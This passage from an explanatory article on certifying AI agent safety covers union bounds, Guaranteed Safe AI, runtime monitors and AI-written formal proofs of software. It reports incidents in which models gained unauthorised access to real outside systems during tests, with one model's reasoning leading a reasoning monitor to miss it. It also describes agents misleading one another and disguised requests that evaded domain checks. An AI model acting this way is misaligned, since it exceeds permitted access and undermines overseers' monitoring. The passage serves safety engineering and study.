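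Bensalem and colleagues also consider a less favourable case, using illustrative figures loosely based on published tests. The user layer succeeds 95% of the time, the operational layer 90% and the functional layer 92%. The union bound then guarantees only that at least 77% of tasks are safe. If the operational layer's success rate dropped to 75%, the guarantee would fall to 62%, and raising both other layers to 99% would bring it back only to 73%. But an effective user layer may remove plans that would have failed in the later layers. If those layers succeed on 94% and 96% of the remaining plans, the chain rule gives 85.7% safe tasks.

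One of their formulas, meant to improve on the union bound, is wrong. It adds back the chance that each pair of layers fails together but does not subtract the chance that all three fail. In the example it gives 83.0%, above the exact answer of 82.6% for the same inputs, so it cannot be a lower bound. Adding back only two of the three pairs gives a valid lower bound of 81%.

### Measuring the rates, and keeping them true

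Nobody can calculate a language model's failure rate from its design, so engineers have to measure it. If tasks were independent, about 300 runs without a failure would support a rate below 1% with 95% confidence. To be 95% confident that all three layers are below 1%, engineers would need about 410 such runs for each, because every additional estimate adds a chance of error. Together, those limits would support an overall failure rate below 3%, which testing the whole agent from end to end would support after only about 100 runs without a failure. Certifying the layers separately therefore takes more testing at first, but it helps later because engineers can trace a failure to a particular layer's guarantee and can change the robot's movement control without retesting the permission checks.

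The tasks are not independent, however. Each step of a language-model agent depends on everything earlier in the same session, and the same instruction can lead to different plans. Bensalem and colleagues list statistical methods that tolerate some dependence, including forms of conformal prediction that don't require exchangeability. Nobody has yet extended these methods to several different layers that share one model, so Bensalem and colleagues call their bounds "a principled certification target rather than deployable certificates". When a company replaces the underlying model, it can keep the contracts but must redo the measurements.

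Attackers make measured rates even less reliable. In one test that Bensalem and colleagues cite, leading models failed to recognise about 12% of requests outside their permitted domain, and about 71% when the testers disguised the requests. A bell curve fitted to ordinary driving already fails to account for rare human behaviour, and attackers deliberately search for rare cases.

Conditions also change after deployment. A supplier may redesign its website, or the model may start to produce plans unlike any the engineers tested. An ordinary contract guarantees nothing once its assumption is violated, even slightly. Bensalem and colleagues want to replace it with a robust contract, in which a small violation of the assumption weakens the guarantee at most proportionately.

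This requires a way to measure the size of a violation. A car's braking can be measured in metres per second squared, but no comparable scale exists for the meaning of a plan. Differences in wording are a poor measure, because "pay €100" and "pay €1000" differ by a single character, while "pay the invoice" and "settle the bill" mean the same thing and share only one word.

Several agents working together raise a problem that the three layers do not address. The user layer checks a plan against one human's wishes but does not check messages from other agents. One agent may pass on a faulty instruction that another trusts. Agents may also mislead one another by selecting which true facts to share, or drift away from sensible reasoning over a long exchange. Bensalem and colleagues suggest a further layer that traces every instruction back to a verified person. This would help against false instructions,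 but a record of who authorised each instruction would not expose a misleading selection of facts.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a more ambitious approach, which they called Guaranteed Safe AI. It has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the surroundings may respond to the AI system's actions. A safety specification defines which outcomes are unacceptable. A verifier checks a proof that, according to the world model, a proposed action cannot lead to such an outcome, or does so only with a stated small probability. The AI system submits proposed actions, and the surrounding software carries out only those that pass.

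The British research agency ARIA funds such work through its Safeguarded AI programme. In the second version of the programme's thesis, Ammann (2026) observes that AI agents now write software far faster than anyone can verify it. The programme aims to close this gap by also using AI for the modelling and the proofs.

Critics accept that such a scheme can work in a closed, well-understood system, but object that nobody can write an adequate model of an open world. To prove that an agent's email is harmless, for example, the world model must cover whatever the recipient might do after reading it. If the model includes everything a person could do, some of those reactions will be disastrous, so the verifier must reject every email. If the model leaves out unlikely reactions, the verifier can approve emails, but the proof does not hold when a recipient reacts in one of those ways. Critics expect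 a similar dilemma for a gate around a driving system, which would either restrict the car too much for it to drive well or allow actions that nobody can prove safe.

Critics of safety guarantees complain that supporters point to closed systems when asked whether guarantees are feasible, and to general-purpose AI when asked why they matter. A working demonstration would impress these critics more than further papers.

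Supporters reply that a world model has to be conservative, not exact, which means that whatever really happens must lie within the range the model allows. A model of a cooling system might state only that the temperature stays below 50 degrees, and that can be enough for a proof. The rule for following distances also needs only a limit on how hard the vehicle in front can brake, not a prediction of when it will brake. Similarly, the specification can list the states that the system must not enter, without defining everything that people value.

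Supporters also rely on runtime checks. A monitor compares what happens with what the world model allows, and switches to a cautious fallback as soon as the two disagree. Operators can approve the system for a limited period and shut it down unless it passes verification again. In a design called black-box simplex, a capable but unproven controller runs alongside a more cautious one. The verifier only has to show, while the system is running, that the cautious controller could still return the system to safety after the next step or two.

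The same idea could apply to the invoice agent. If the bank holds each payment for a day, during which a clerk can cancel it, the designers only have to prove that every payment stays cancellable for that long. They don't need to model how criminals forge invoices, though the company still depends on the clerk to notice a forgery.

Every guarantee about a system with neighbours is conditional, and monitoring the condition makes the guarantee more useful, so relying on a monitor does not amount to admitting that no guarantee exists, as some critics claim. A more serious difficulty is that a monitor detects only departures in what it measures, so a forged invoice that looks exactly like a genuine one triggers no alarm. The monitor must also react while the fallback can still help. If a car detects ice only once it is already sliding, the monitor has reacted too late.

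Events in 2026 have supported each side on a different point. Supporters expected AI to make proofs much easier to produce, and it has. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's AI model, Claude, wrote a complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, working largely by itself for 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

But an open deployment has no exact statement to prove, unlike Fermat's Last Theorem. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses an engineer at Anthropic who had Claude translate the company's agent-building kit into formal logic. A couple of short prompts produced 16 sets of fixes for real bugs. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, welcome this as a way to find bugs but say it does not establish whether the code is correct. They think the hard part is now choosing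 the model, the assumptions and the specification. Category Labs, which is verifying the Monad blockchain's software, likewise reports that a proof about a design can miss errors when the program departs from the model.

Making proofs easier to produce does not answer the objection about the email's recipient. Guaranteed Safe AI looks practical for an agent's own actions and for systems with precise interfaces. The critics have the better case on harm caused by persuasion, deception or misunderstanding, because no one has described a set of human reactions that is both realistic and small enough to be useful.

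### Tests that were not isolated

Even assumptions that are easy to check can be false. In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Any promise that the tests could not affect outsiders depended on the tests being isolated, so it did not hold.

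The false assumption went unnoticed for months. One case dates from January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August, in records missed by its first search of about 141,000 transcripts. A later search covered roughly 481 million. A small program that tries to reach an outside address before and during each test, and stops the test if it gets through, could have exposed the open connection far sooner.

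Such a check should not depend on the agent's account of its situation. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. These monitors would have missed one of the incidents, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Other monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour.

Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. But it also faults the models, which tended to disregard evidence that the systems were real, and it treats isolation as only one of several necessary defences. A guarantee that relies on isolation alone gives no protection once the isolation fails, so how the agent behaves when the guarantee's assumptions don't hold also matters.

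### Proofs about software that already exists

Engineers can sometimes prove that an old program will not do certain things, instead of guarding against everything it might do. This used to be too expensive for most software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 widely available open-source libraries, in a project with the verification company Theorem. A library is ready-made code that many programs share, for example to read a file format.

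Fuzz tests are small programs that feed a library huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes, but they can try only some of the possible inputs. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the project converted existing fuzz tests into formal statements about every input up to a certain size, and Claude then wrote the proofs. The proofs came to about 180 million lines for Rocq, a program that checks each step. The work also uncovered hundreds of bugs that years of fuzzing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a library for reading XML data.

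EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs covering 239 test programs. For any input under 64 megabytes, each program ends normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs apply to the compiled code, so they do not depend on the compiler that translated the source code into machine instructions. They assume that the processor and the Linux operating system behave as the mathematical model describes.

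Memory errors are especially dangerous for an agent's neighbours because they can let an attacker take control of a program and make it do almost anything. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* (2026) attributes 70% of all security vulnerabilities to such errors. Once a proof rules them out in a library, an attacker can no longer exploit them with a malformed file to hijack it. The library may still return a wrong answer, but its possible behaviour is much more limited. For legacy software, this is the closest equivalent to a physical limit on behaviour, such as the limit tyres place on how hard a car can brake.

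The proofs do not cover larger inputs or parts of a library that the tests never call. They assume a RISC-V processor, whereas most servers use other designs. Most also do not establish that the library's output is correct. For one component, the compression code in the Linux kernel, Claude also proved that the program follows its published standard.

The value of a correctness proof depends on the statement it proves. Suppose a theorem guarantees that compressing a file and then decompressing it always returns the original. A program that returns every file unchanged satisfies this theorem without compressing anything. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the field but warns that people use "formally verified" to mean many different things, and that formally verified software can still have bugs. A proof that a program ends normally also does not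 limit how long it takes, and slow answers were enough to set off the retry overloads described earlier.

Other engineers are extending the method to more common processors. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents a machine-checked proof of how a complete Linux program, including its standard library code, behaves on an x86 processor. x86 is harder to model than RISC-V, but many more computers use it.

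Verified libraries help an agent's designers most on machines that their own company runs, where the designers can install the verified version and confirm that it is in place. They usually cannot tell which version a supplier's website or a bank's server is running, so for those neighbours they have to keep the timeouts, spending limits and delays that they would need if the library had never been verified.
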